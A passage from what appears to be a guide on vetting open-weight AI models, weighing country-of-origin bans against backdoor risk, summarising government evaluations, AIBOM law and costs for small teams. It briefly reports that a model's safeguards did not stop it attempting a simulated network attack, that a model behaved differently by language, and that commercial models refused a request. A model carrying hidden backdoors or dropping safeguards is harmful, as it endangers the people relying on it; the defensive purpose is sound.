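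The best argument for a country rule is that testing can't exclude a backdoor. If two models pass the same tests, it is reasonable to ask who had the opportunity and a motive to plant a backdoor, and whether a government could have forced the developer to do so. A country rule also addresses dependence, a concern that a clean scan doesn't resolve. Luong, writing for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open releases and low prices create a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

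However, the known malicious models on Hugging Face came from anonymous or look-alike accounts, and a rule about the developer's country would not have stopped people from downloading a fake OpenAI model. Running a Chinese model on one's own machines is also very different from sending data to a service in China. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) found that a wide range of actors produce China's open-weight models, so a developer's nationality alone is a crude guide to how carefully it works.

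Rules based on country of origin are also hard to apply. An American company may fine-tune a Qwen model and sell it under its own name. Friedman and Leiserson also point out that datasets often come from many countries. A company can't enforce a ban on Chinese models without knowing what its models derive from, so it needs the same lineage records it would use for a recall.

Government evaluations support neither a blanket ban nor blanket trust. They mostly measure ability and safeguards:

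- CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated company network *The Last Ones*, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.
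- An earlier CAISI evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Weak safeguards make a model more useful to attackers but don't endanger the company that runs it for honest work. The censorship result matters more to that company because it shows that a model can behave differently in a language nobody tested, so the insurer should test its model in every language its customers use.

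A developer's country is a reasonable factor in assessing a system that controls a power grid, where one hidden trigger could cause a disaster, but a weak reason to reject a model that summarises documents on a disconnected machine. A blanket ban by country would have denied Hugging Face what was probably the strongest open-weight model available in July, after the commercial models had refused its requests.

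### What law and procurement rules require

Most companies that download models for internal use probably have no general legal duty to keep an AIBOM in 2026. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, emphasises that the G7 guidance is voluntary. CISA's document also creates no new requirements.

Companies that sell products have additional documentation duties. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The AI Act requires documentation of a high-risk system's components, training data and data sources, but it does not require an AIBOM. The Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

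According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. Contracts can require more than the law does. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components, and Friedman and Leiserson suggest extending such inventories to models and datasets. A supplier should check each contract for inventory duties and country restrictions.

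Friedman and Leiserson warn against requiring AIBOMs before there is agreement on their minimum contents. Suppliers would have to prepare different versions for different customers, and might collect a lot of data that does little to reduce risk. Friedman and Leiserson suggest first requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. This is cheaper, but customers would have to trust the answers, and in a recall each customer would have to ask the supplier and wait for a reply.

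### The cost for a small team

If the full process takes 12 hours of staff time per model, a team that admits 20 models a year would spend 240 hours on it, or six working weeks, which few small teams could justify.

A shorter version might take an hour. The team accepts only formats that store weights as data, reads the prompt template, refuses any custom code and loads the model on an isolated machine. It then records the digests, source, parent and owner in a spreadsheet. If only four of the 20 models will control tools or read sensitive data, the team can use the full process only for those and spend 64 hours a year.

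Small teams can also save work on enforcement. A team with two servers can use a few lines in the start-up script to compare a model's digest with the approved list. Using fewer models also reduces the work, because each one needs new checks whenever its version changes. A hosted model avoids most of this work, but the customer has no files to check and depends on the provider to announce a problem.

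If the team has to drop something, it should keep the digests and the parent records. It can run a behaviour test at any time, but a year later it may be unable to work out which model someone compressed.
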